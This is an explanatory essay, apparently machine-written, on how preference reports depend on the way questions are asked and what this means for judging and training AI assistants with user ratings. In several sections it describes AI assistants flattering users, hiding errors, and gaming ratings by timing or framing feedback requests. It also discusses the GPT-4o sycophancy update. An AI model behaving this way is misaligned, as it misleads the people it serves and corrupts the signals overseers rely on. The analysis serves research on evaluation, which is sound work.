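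Someone who has experienced both outcomes of a choice seems a better judge of it. A traveller who has taken slow trips and busy ones can compare them from experience, although tiredness may make the second trip worse, or lessons from the first may make it better. For larger choices, nobody gets both outcomes from the same starting point. A parent remembers life before children but doesn't know what life at fifty would have been like without them. Testimony from people who chose differently can help, but they may have wanted different things from the start.

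Researchers could reduce that last difficulty by randomly assigning similar travellers to the two plans and asking each group whether they would rather have had the other one. If most people in both groups said no, that would be good evidence of double endorsement. The mug market came close to such a test, since people on both sides tended to stay with what they had been randomly given. The experiment would show that the problem exists but wouldn't solve it, because both groups would still be content with their own plan.

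Another reply is to discount any endorsement that the helper caused. This seems right if the assistant misreported the traveller's choice, hid plan A, or asked for reasons until the traveller had talked themselves into plan B. But good help also causes endorsement. If the assistant finds a small museum and the traveller comes to love it, discounting their approval because the assistant caused it would exclude the best evidence that the assistant helped.

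A narrower rule would discount endorsement only if it depended on something the traveller didn't know. The assistant could show the traveller the original choice and both plans, explain how it had influenced the decision, and ask again. Someone who had defended plan B only because they believed they had picked it might then change their mind. The Swedish results suggest, though, that some of the effect could survive a correction if they had already argued for the plan. A traveller who enjoyed plan B would probably still endorse it, and a parent who knows that having a child changed what they value would probably still endorse having had the child. The rule can exclude approval that depends on a trick, but it can't help us choose between two outcomes that the person would endorse knowing fully how each came about.

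## What conflicting reports say about a person's good

When someone's verdict on two outcomes depends on the question, what it means for their good depends on why their verdict should count at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes several reasons for listening to the annotators who judge AI outputs. Developers can treat an annotator's judgment as *evidence* about a separate matter, such as whether an answer is harmful. Or they can give annotators *authority*, so that the judgment is a reason to change the system even if the developers disagree and no answer is the correct one. (Coyne also describes annotators who merely extend the developers' own judgments to new cases, which has no obvious counterpart when people judge their own lives.)

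Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority just from being an annotator. A traveller has a much stronger claim to authority over their own holiday, but their answers can also serve as evidence. Whether a seventh sight will exhaust them is a question of fact, which they are well placed to judge but could get wrong. They have the authority to decide whether to spend the last afternoon in a museum or with a friend. Coyne points out that a question's wording can suggest whether it seeks evidence or a decision. "How much do you think you would enjoy plan B?" asks for evidence, while "Which plan should I book?" asks for a decision.

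If a report is evidence, a question effect is measurement error. Let g(x) be how good outcome x really is for the person. The average report m(x, q) is then

m(x, q) = g(x) + b(x, q)

where b is the bias that question q introduces. Suppose the traveller rates plan A two points above plan B when they see each plan alone, and one point below it when they see both. If the plans are equally good, both questions are biased. If B is really one point better, only the separate ratings are biased, and if A is really two points better, only the joint ones are. Repeating the questions can't show which is true. Averaging the two results puts A half a point ahead, but this is right only if the biases happen to cancel.

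If the traveller has the authority to decide the matter, their answer can't be a misreport, but two contradictory answers leave the matter undecided. The law resolves some conflicts of this kind by letting a later will replace an earlier one, which works when people have changed their minds. But if the traveller would pick A under one question and B under the other on any day, following the latest answer lets whoever asks last determine the outcome.

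### Better only if no choice goes the other way

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) develop a version of the authority view. They suggest that choices should guide policy "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". Their method respects people's choices when those choices agree and accepts that there may be no ranking when they conflict.

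They describe each choice by a set of available options, X, and a surrounding condition, d, such as the time of the choice, the way someone presents the options, or which option has the label "status quo". C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose from X under condition d. Option x is better than option y, written x P* y, if

y is not in C(X, d) for any admitted (X, d) where X contains both x and y.

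In other words, x is better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

The traveller's separate ratings don't count as choices, because rating one plan is not choosing between two. If the traveller's only choice was to pick B when the plans were side by side, this method makes B better. To get a conflict, we have to turn the ratings into choices. Suppose the assistant tells the traveller that several plans are available, shows them weeks apart so that the traveller judges each on its own, and books the one the traveller scores highest. The scores below come from the earlier arithmetic for the two trips, with two more plans added.

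| Plan | Sights | Booking errors | Score when seen alone | Score side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2.6 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 1 | −0.2 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 1 | −1.4 | 1 |
| D | 7 | 0 | 3.8 | 11 |

The traveller chooses A over B under one condition and B over A under the other, so neither is better and the result is "no ranking". But both are better than C, and D is better than all the others. This still gives the assistant useful guidance, because correcting the error in plan B would be an improvement however the question is asked. With these choices, the method in effect treats the traveller as two people, one for each way of asking, and counts a change as an improvement only if both would choose it.

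The same reasoning applies to the traveller who would pay $20 to have the error corrected but would want $50 to put up with it. If we treat the starting point as merely a surrounding condition and ignore small differences in income, a correction is an improvement if it costs less than $20, not worth making if it costs more than $50, and unranked in between. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion approaches the standard economic one as inconsistencies shrink, so small question effects leave only small gaps in the ranking.

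The method also handles circular choices. Someone might pick Rome over Paris, Paris over Vienna, and Vienna over Rome. If all three cities are available, they must still pick one, say Rome. Vienna then doesn't count as better than Rome, because the person chose Rome when Vienna was available. The general proof works the same way. If every option in a group were worse than another option in it, a person offered the whole group could not choose any of them, which contradicts the fact that people do choose.

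### Leaving out suspect conditions

Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude some choices from the comparison, mainly on the ground that the person misunderstood what was available, perhaps because they overlooked something, forgot it or made a wrong forecast. In one of their examples, someone chooses x after hearing the options described, but y after receiving part of the description in writing. If the room was dark, the choice of x is the better guide. In another, American visitors to Britain know that traffic comes from the right but look only to the left before stepping into the road, so their choice to step out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit by a car.

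Excluding one of the traveller's choices can restore a ranking of the two plans, but which plan ranks higher depends on which choice we exclude. If the traveller didn't know that seven sights was a lot, and needed to know this to understand what plan B offered, we can set aside the choice based on separate scores, and B is better. If the side-by-side screen showed the sights in large type and the booking error in a footnote, we can set aside the choice made from that screen, and A is better. A few factual questions might reveal which problem occurred. But if the traveller understood both plans on both occasions, we have no reason to exclude either choice, and the conflict remains.

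Counting how often each plan wins wouldn't resolve the conflict, because researchers can invent any number of variations on one question, and Bernheim and Rangel note that a rare condition may be the one that helps people choose well. Asking the traveller which of the two questions to trust wouldn't resolve it either, because the answer is another choice made under another condition. Somebody would have to decide that this answer outranks the others. Armstrong similarly argued that deciding what should settle a person's values is itself a value judgment. Researchers could ask the traveller to make that decision too, but the same question would arise about the new answer, with no natural place to stop.

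The criterion's main weakness is that a contrary choice under a single question is enough to remove a ranking, so adding conditions can only reduce the number of rankings. A company could defend a bad plan with one misleading screen on which travellers choose it, and critics would then have to show that the screen misled travellers. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if every conceivable condition counts, inconsistencies might make choice almost useless as a guide. Even a consistent choice can be misinformed. If the traveller underestimates the walking in plan B however the question is asked, always choosing B doesn't prove that it suits them. Excluding all such choices could leave no choices to use as evidence. For people with severe dementia, whose choices may all be suspect, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of otherwise similar people instead.

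### Learning from people whose choices don't change

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, make much more use of other people's choices. Suppose 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do so when they have to opt out. Someone who opts in has gone against the default, so they would presumably also have allowed it if that had been the default. Likewise, the 35% who opt out would presumably have refused under either rule. Together they make up 75% of customers, of whom 40/75, or 53%, prefer to share their data. In general, if L is the lower share choosing an option and H the higher one, the share of consistent people who prefer it is

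L / (L + 1 − H)

Nobody has to answer both versions of the question, but the calculation needs four assumptions. First, the way the question is asked doesn't change what people want from the options themselves. Second, the groups who see each version are alike, as random assignment would ensure. Third, people who would choose the same option under both versions prefer that option. Fourth, the change of version pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

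In the survey about Communist reporters, 36% or 73% of people would admit them, depending on the order of the questions. The formula implies that 63% of people would give the same answer in either order, and that 57% of these were in favour. But its assumptions may not hold. If hearing about American reporters first led people to consider a different question, about equal treatment, the order changed more than the presentation. Smith's figures on confidence in companies seem to conflict with the assumption about direction, since the same statements lowered some people's confidence and raised others'.

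The preferences of the remaining people are harder to infer. Goldin and Reck studied an American firm where 49.1% of new employees joined a pension plan when they had to opt in, and 85.9% when they had to opt out. Under the four assumptions, 63.2% of employees would make the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of these preferred to join. An estimate of how many employees in the whole workforce preferred to join depends on what one assumes about the other 36.8%, whose choice depended on the default.

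| Assumption | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|
| The default may push some people in the opposite direction | 35.0% to 100% |
| The default pushes everyone the same way | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| In addition, inconsistent employees want the same as consistent ones of similar pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| Instead, among similar employees, those who followed the default had less at stake | 69.2% |

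Goldin and Reck found a sign that the two groups differ. In parts of the workforce where more people chose consistently, a larger share of those consistent people wanted to join. They also suggest looking for something that makes people more or less susceptible to the default without changing what they want, such as time pressure. If extra time made another 20% of customers consistent, and raised the share of all customers who consistently allow use of their data from 40% to 45%, then a quarter (5/20) of the newly consistent customers would prefer to share their data. This would be direct evidence about the preferences of people whose choices depend on the default when they are in a hurry.

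The traveller who chooses A under one question and B under the other is inconsistent. For such people, this approach estimates what similar travellers prefer, so the assistant should book plan B if most consistent travellers with the same age, budget and interests choose it. That may be a sensible bet, but it could easily be wrong for this traveller, whose choice may depend on the question precisely because they weigh sights against errors differently from other people. There may also be no preference to estimate. Goldin and Reck accept that, for anyone who thinks inconsistent people lack a preference worth recovering, the analysis covers only the consistent ones.

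### Showing people their own contradictions

A more direct approach is to show people the conflict and ask what they want to do about it. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), people who revise choices that broke a rule regard their original behaviour as irrational. People who keep those choices regard breaking the rule as rational, which suggests the rule may not be a good standard for them.

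In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, to consider rules for choosing between lotteries. One rule was transitivity. Another required that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the rejected options is removed. For each rule, participants could either let it determine a choice that might affect their pay or make that choice themselves. They adopted the six standard rules about 85% of the time, but adopted deliberately absurd opposites of these rules only about 10% of the time. They then chose between lotteries and often broke the rules they had adopted. People who had adopted a rule broke it no less often than people who hadn't.

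The researchers showed participants 468 of these conflicts and let them change the lottery choice, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict as it was in 37%. The results varied widely between rules. Participants changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with the rule about rejected options, but in only 29% of conflicts with the rule against picking a lottery that is worse in every respect, even though they had adopted this rule most often.

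Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data. If people revise because they see a mistake, they should revise more often to follow a standard rule than to follow its absurd opposite. Bayle and colleagues found clear evidence of this for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the one about rejected options. For some of the others, too few people had adopted the opposite rule to allow much comparison. In a new online experiment with 451 people, participants corrected an average of 21% of their violations of the rule about rejected options, against 7% for its opposite. The difference supports the original finding, but most violations remained. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people may struggle to recognise violations of complicated rules even after an explanation. If so, people don't always endorse the choices they leave unchanged.

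*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports an experiment in which 596 Cornell students made hypothetical retirement investments. The researchers presented the same risks in different ways, for example as a two-stage gamble or as a single gamble with the same overall chances. They later showed students pairs of their answers and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way or differently in the two cases. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, the average inconsistency rate fell from 22.4% to 8.4% by the end. These students revised 46.0% of inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of consistent ones, so the invitation to reconsider didn't by itself make them change their answers. It is harder to rule out that they felt they ought to resolve a contradiction once someone had pointed it out, since the consistent pairs contained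 none.

The revisions made students more consistent, but Benjamin and colleagues found no sign that students became more or less cautious on average. Inconsistency about whether a choice should depend on what might have happened but didn't, which is a kind of reference point, did not decline. Students apparently regarded many of the other framing effects as mistakes, but not this one. That fits the idea that some comparisons are part of what people care about.

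The assistant could tell the traveller that they scored plan A higher when they saw each plan alone but picked plan B when they saw both. If the traveller then settles on B because they hadn't realised how many sights it offered, B is better by their own standard. We can't predict from the experiments which plan they would settle on, and they might keep both answers.

However, a request to reconsider puts the two plans side by side, so it probably favours whichever plan does better in joint evaluation. Sunstein argues that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable in general. The choice blindness experiments also suggest that asking people to account for a choice can change what they choose later. Someone who revises may be correcting a mistake or forming a preference on the spot. The assistant could check by presenting the conflict in different ways to similar travellers. If their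 final plans depended on the presentation, reconsidering would only have replaced one question effect with another.

### Nothing underneath

Goldin and Reck's estimates and the revision experiments are most useful if a person has a preference that the question has distorted. In 1990 Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the alternatives with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says "they ain't nothing till I call them". The psychologist Paul Slovic, who with Sarah Lichtenstein had found in 1971 that people often choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, came to a view close to the last umpire's. In his 1995 article *The Construction of Preference*, he argued that people often construct their preferences when asked, drawing on whatever the method of asking makes prominent.

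In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised attempts to find what people really want by stripping away their errors. They argued that these attempts treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. Suppose a diner wants cake more when it is at the front of the counter than when it is at the back. Perfect information and unlimited powers of reasoning would let the diner notice this, but wouldn't show which desire was the true one, because good reasoning doesn't require a desire for cake to be independent of where the cake is.

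On this view, there is no further fact about which plan the traveller really prefers, and the assistant shouldn't claim to have discovered one.

This argument is persuasive for close decisions between things people value in different ways, but it doesn't show that every answer is as good as any other. The Italian students who misread the cumulative death figures could have been wrong about which treatment they wanted, even without a complete ranking of all possible treatments. And the traveller may be quite sure that plan D beats both A and B. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Benjamin and colleagues cite, describes an underlying preference more modestly, as "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute", of what matters most to them. Such an account needn't describe anything that existed before someone drew it up, but facts about the person can still make it better or worse.

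### Keeping both plans open

If people don't have consistent preferences, perhaps the aim should be to give them opportunities, as Sugden proposed in his 2004 article *The Opportunity Criterion*. In his account, someone with a larger set of options has more opportunity than someone with only part of that set, whatever either of them would choose. A person can want to be free to act on whatever desires they turn out to have, and can take responsibility for the result, without knowing in advance what they will want.

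For the trip, offering both plans is better than offering only A or only B, so the assistant should show the traveller both and book whichever they pick. It hasn't failed if they would have picked the other plan on a different day. An assistant that books plan B without asking fails this standard even if the traveller later rates plan B a 9, because the traveller never had the chance to choose plan A.

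But people often ask for help so that they don't have to choose. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who would choose strawberry jam over any other single flavour, or over nothing, but who buys nothing when there are thirty flavours, even though thirty provide more opportunity than two. The example is loosely based on a well-known experiment. Comparing sets of options also doesn't help when neither set contains the other. An assistant with room for only two plans on the screen still has to decide which two to show and which to put first, and the opportunity criterion doesn't help with either decision.

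### Adding up the hours

Daniel Kahneman proposed avoiding overall verdicts as far as possible. In work with Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin in 1997, and in his 1999 essay *Objective Happiness*, he argued that how good an episode was for someone depends on how they felt at each moment of it. If u(t) is how good or bad the person feels at time t, with zero as neutral, the value of an episode lasting from 0 to T is

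U = ∫ u(t) dt, from t = 0 to T

which is the average feeling multiplied by the length of the episode.

People's judgments of whole episodes seem to neglect how long the episodes last. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, participants held one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When the researchers asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one, even though it included all the discomfort of the shorter trial and more, but ended less badly.

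Suppose both trips last 20 waking hours. On plan A, the traveller feels an average of 6, for a total of 120. On plan B, they feel 7 for 17 hours, 3 for two hours when they are tired, and −4 for an hour spent sorting out the booking. The total is 121, so B is slightly better. In a rating after the trip, the hour spent on the booking could count for much more than one hour in twenty, especially if it came at the end. With other feelings the sum could favour A, but the result wouldn't depend on whether the traveller had seen the plans together or separately.

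The assistant can record the traveller's feelings only on the trip they take, so it has to predict how they would have felt on the other one. The momentary ratings are also answers to questions. Their sum is meaningful only if the traveller uses the scale in the same way from hour to hour and a 6 for two hours counts as much as a 4 for three. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim concludes that measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties.

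A deeper objection is that people want things other than pleasant feelings. The traveller may have planned the whole trip around visiting the village where their grandmother was born, and may not care that the bus ride there is miserable. Adding up how the traveller felt each hour would rate the trip lower for including the visit. Kahneman himself concluded in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that an account of well-being can't ignore what people want.

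### The duties of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person's preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, and it is unclear what it means to follow preferences that change or that conflict between contexts. Some values may also have no common measure. A model could score sights and booking errors separately and rank one plan above another only if it is at least as good on both. Such a model would leave A and B unranked and put D above them, as Bernheim and Rangel's method does.

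Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow "normative standards appropriate to their social roles". A system with a narrow task would have standards for that task, while a general assistant would have to meet the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. The proposal resembles Benthall and Shekman's comparison with fiduciaries such as doctors and trustees.

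Whatever the exact standards are, a good travel assistant would presumably check its bookings, correct the error in plan B if it could, and otherwise tell the traveller about it before they paid. If it hid the error, it would fail in its duty even if the traveller came home delighted. It would also ask about anything that might decide between the plans, such as a bad knee or a sight the traveller had always wanted to see. After doing all this, it could acceptably book either plan without working out which one the traveller really preferred.

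But an assistant can do everything its role requires and still book the less suitable plan. If the standards for the role include serving the client's interests, the assistant needs some view of what those interests are, and the conflicting reports become relevant again. Drawing up the standards also means asking people what a good assistant should do, and the wording and order of those questions can affect the answers. This is probably a minor problem for a duty that people accept however it is described, such as not hiding a known error. It is more serious where opinion is less settled, such as on whether an assistant should book the trip a client asked for or the one it expects them to enjoy more.

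## Using reports as the test of whether AI helped

A company that runs a travel assistant needs a way to tell how often the assistant's help goes well, and it usually asks the users. A *success criterion* is the rule for deciding whether an episode of help went well or badly. "The user clicked thumbs up" is one such rule, and "the user still approved a month later" is another. If a traveller clicks thumbs up on a plan and later arrives to find no hotel reservation, the help succeeded by the first rule and probably failed by the second.

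### Five choices behind one score

Anyone who uses reports to judge whether AI helped has to decide whom to ask, when to ask, what words to use, what to compare the outcome with, and how to combine the answers. Even a thumbs-up button involves all five choices, though its designer leaves some of them to the user.

| Method | Who answers | Question | Comparison | Timing | Combined as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
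| Thumbs up or down | Users who choose to click | Often only an icon | Whatever the user has in mind | During or just after the conversation | Share of thumbs up |
| Star rating | Users who respond to a request | "How was it?", from 1 to 5 | Usually the user's expectations | Usually just after | Average |
| Pairwise vote | Annotators or users who see two answers | "Which is better?" | The other answer | Usually before acting on either | Share of wins |
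| Follow-up survey | Users who can still be reached and reply | Satisfaction, regret or later approval | Often the user's memory of life before | Days or months later | Average or share |

The choice of whom to ask can matter as much as the wording. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, warns that people who click its thumbs buttons may not be typical users, and that they are more likely to click when a conversation was notably good or bad. Suppose an assistant pleases 700 of its 1,000 users, but 10% of the disappointed users click and only 2% of the pleased ones do. It gets 14 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down, so 32% of its ratings are positive. Another assistant pleases only 600 of its 1,000 users, but its failures are less notable, so 2% of each group click. It gets 12 thumbs up and 8 thumbs down, or 60% positive, which is nearly twice the score of the assistant that pleased more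 people.

Developers choose their paid annotators and tell them what counts as a good answer. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback is partly survey research, because developers collect and combine people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because the result determines what a system may say. They examined OpenAI's public technical reports and product documents from 2017 onwards. They conclude that current methods fall short of established survey standards on whether the questions measure what they are supposed to, which population the annotators represent, and how developers combine and interpret the answers.

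A survey researcher who told respondents which answers were good would ruin the survey, but a moderator is supposed to apply the company's rules. Instructing annotators is therefore a fault only if the company later presents their judgments as what people prefer. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that developers disclose too little for outsiders to assess whose values a system reflects.

### When the same question is fair to both

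Developers have a reasonable defence against question effects. They seldom need to know exactly how satisfied people are, only which of two assistants serves them better, and if users of both answer the same question, it should affect both scores equally. Let s(x) be how good outcome x was for the person, and let b(q) be the amount that question q adds to the average report:

r(x, q) = s(x) + b(q)

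For two outcomes x and y, the difference between the reports is then

r(x, q) − r(y, q) = s(x) − s(y)

The question's effect has cancelled out.

But many question effects depend on the outcome. A booking error weighs more heavily when a traveller sees one plan than when they can also see how many extra sights it offers. We then have to write the effect as b(x, q), and the difference becomes

r(x, q) − r(y, q) = [s(x) − s(y)] + [b(x, q) − b(y, q)]

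The second bracket can outweigh the first. Suppose one travel assistant flatters its users and leaves out awkward details, while another is frank about them. The frank assistant's help is worth 7 and the flattering one's is worth 6, but users have a better impression of the flattering one until the trip begins.

| | Value of the help | Effect of asking after the chat | Rating after the chat | Effect of asking after the trip | Rating after the trip |
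|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering assistant | 6 | +2 | 8 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Frank assistant | 7 | +0.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 7 |

A company that always asks after the chat will score the flattering assistant half a point higher, while one that always asks after the trip will score the frank assistant a point and a half higher, even though each company treats both assistants the same way. The example also assumes that the help has a definite value to the traveller. If it doesn't, the choice of question partly determines which assistant counts as better.

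Changing the question can reverse which of two assistants scores higher, even if the change affects all users in the same way. Suppose one assistant's help is always worth 6 points, while another's is worth 4 half the time and 9 the other half. If users click thumbs up for anything worth at least 5, the first assistant scores 100% and the second 50%. If the button is labeled "Excellent" and users expect at least 7, the first scores zero and the second still scores 50%. The label raises everyone's standard by the same two points, but the effect doesn't cancel out when the assistants are compared, because a click records only whether the help met the standard.

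Comparing two assistants with the same question is safest when the question doesn't bring out or hide the differences between them. A company can test this by asking two different questions about both assistants. If one assistant's lead changes with the question, at least one question is biased towards one of them. If the lead stays the same, both questions may be fair, or they may share a bias.

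### Training on a single report

A question that compares two finished assistants fairly well can become misleading once a developer trains an assistant to score highly on it. Training makes any behavior that led to high reports more common, whether it improved the help or only users' answers to the question, and this can happen without the assistant intending it.

Suppose a developer creates many versions of an assistant and keeps those with the highest average reports. Let the value of the help vary between versions with a variance of σ_s², and the question's effect with a variance of σ_b². If the two are independent and follow bell curves, the share of the gain in reports that reflects better help is on average

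σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_b²)

If the versions vary as much in how well they help as in how they influence the answer, half of the gain is real. If the standard deviation for influence is three times the one for help, only a tenth of the gain is real.

Things are worse when pleasing the user gets in the way of helping them. Let c be the covariance between the two, which is negative when versions that help less tend to get a larger boost from the question. The fraction becomes

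(σ_s² + c) / (σ_s² + σ_b² + 2c)

With σ_s = 1, σ_b = 2 and c = −1.5, this is −0.25, so each extra point of reported satisfaction goes with help that is on average a quarter of a point worse. Flattery might have this effect if the assistant praises an itinerary instead of pointing out that the museum is closed on Mondays.

A travel assistant could also improve its ratings by changing the circumstances in which the question is asked. It could promise four sights and deliver five, although underselling didn't work in Morabito and colleagues' experiment. It could show only plan A, so that the traveller doesn't know plan B has three more sights. Or it could ask for a rating just after sending the plan, before anyone has tried to check in at the hotel. If it writes its own request for feedback, it could also vary the wording, which affected people's choices in the game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues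 studied. A company can prevent much of this by setting the time, the wording and the alternatives itself. But the assistant still controls the conversation before the question, and can flatter the traveller then.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

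OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

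Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an *A/B test*, which compares how people respond to two versions. In these tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, votes between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

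We can learn more from the episode about testing than about training. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not report what happened when it trained the same model without the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that data. But the test clearly failed, since several measures of approval looked good even though the model had a fault serious enough for OpenAI to withdraw the update within days. Those measures all came from users over a short period, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it might seem. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

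User feedback also helped reveal the problem. After the full release, OpenAI monitored how people used the model and what they said about it for two days before deciding that something was wrong. It has since promised to block releases over testers' qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

Average satisfaction can hide harm to a minority of users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that a single default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. If an update makes 95 out of 100 users 0.2 points happier and the other five 3 points worse off, the average still rises by 0.04. A company that looks only at the average would count this as an improvement, even if those five most needed someone to disagree with them.

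### Before and after acting on the advice

The clearest evidence on the timing of reports comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of Claude conversations. The paper considers an interaction disempowering if it makes people's beliefs less accurate, leads them to make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or leads them to act against their values. A transcript seldom shows whether this happened, so the study mostly measures *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether a conversation could have such an effect. For example, an assistant might declare someone's partner "toxic" after hearing one side of an argument.

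Of 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, and about 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to distort actions. To study ratings, the researchers used a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumb up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared each group's share of thumbs up with the share across all rated interactions.

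| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

People liked conversations that might lead them astray, but tended to dislike those in which they had apparently been led astray in their values or actions. In the larger sample, some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then returned to say things like "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them mostly kept believing them, and in the rated sample such conversations got more thumbs up than average.

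This comparison does not show people changing their minds, because the two columns cover different conversations and nobody rated the same conversation twice. The researchers also used expressions of regret as one sign of harm to values and actions, so low ratings for those conversations are partly built into the definition. And there is no way to know how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

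The results still suggest that a follow-up survey would detect a problem only if the person had learned from later events what went wrong. Someone who regrets sending a message can say so a week later, but someone the assistant has persuaded of a conspiracy may be more grateful by then than on the day, because everything since has seemed to confirm it.

Some of the favourable ratings may also be justified. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could reflect a lasting wish to defer to others. A person who hates writing difficult emails may be glad to have one written for them and still be glad a year later. Calling this disempowerment requires evidence that the email went against their values, which the study's measure of disempowerment potential doesn't provide.

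Users' preference for such conversations doesn't automatically carry over into training either. In another test, the researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each and used a preference model, which scores answers much as a reward model does, to pick the best. The developers had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking replies this way didn't much change the share of disempowering ones, so the preference model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for them nor counteracted it.

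### Annotators who contradict themselves

Using trained annotators instead of users may not avoid such problems, because annotators may have no opinion about what they are judging. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether annotators' answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They divide answers into four types and illustrate these with 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person rated an identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on different occasions.

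| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Example of scores from one person | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real opinion | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment that depends on what comes to mind | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 4 |
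| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps still unsettled | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political opinion | 1 |

The researchers selected only inconsistent answers, so these shares do not describe annotators' answers in general. They also assigned the types partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that they classed every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. The ratings might also have varied because PRISM often showed several answers side by side. A polite "Hi there!" may have looked poor beside a warmer greeting one time and good beside a broken one another time.

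Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks: asking about the same item at different times, rewording it without changing its meaning, changing the order of the options, and comparing answers to items that concern the same value. They tried the rewording check on *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. In three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a differently worded request for much the same thing 0.

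Averaging removed the effect of wording in some pairs but not in others. For two questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22.2% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3), so the differences cancelled out like noise. For the two reactor requests, 24.2% of people gave ratings that far apart, and the averages also differed (79.6 and 64.7). This shift might not be an error, because the second request mentioned maximising power output, which some people may have read as a more innocent aim.

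The most striking result concerns what happens when developers leave out inconsistent annotators. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings

A value near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. According to the paper's summary, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

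Both figures seem too high for the effect of removal alone. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points. For the majority verdicts, the researchers simulated votes by groups of five. They report that 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) reversed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. The two counts together are 18.7% of the verdicts, which may be where the published figure comes from. Reversing about one verdict in nine is still a large effect for a choice that developers may regard as routine data cleaning.

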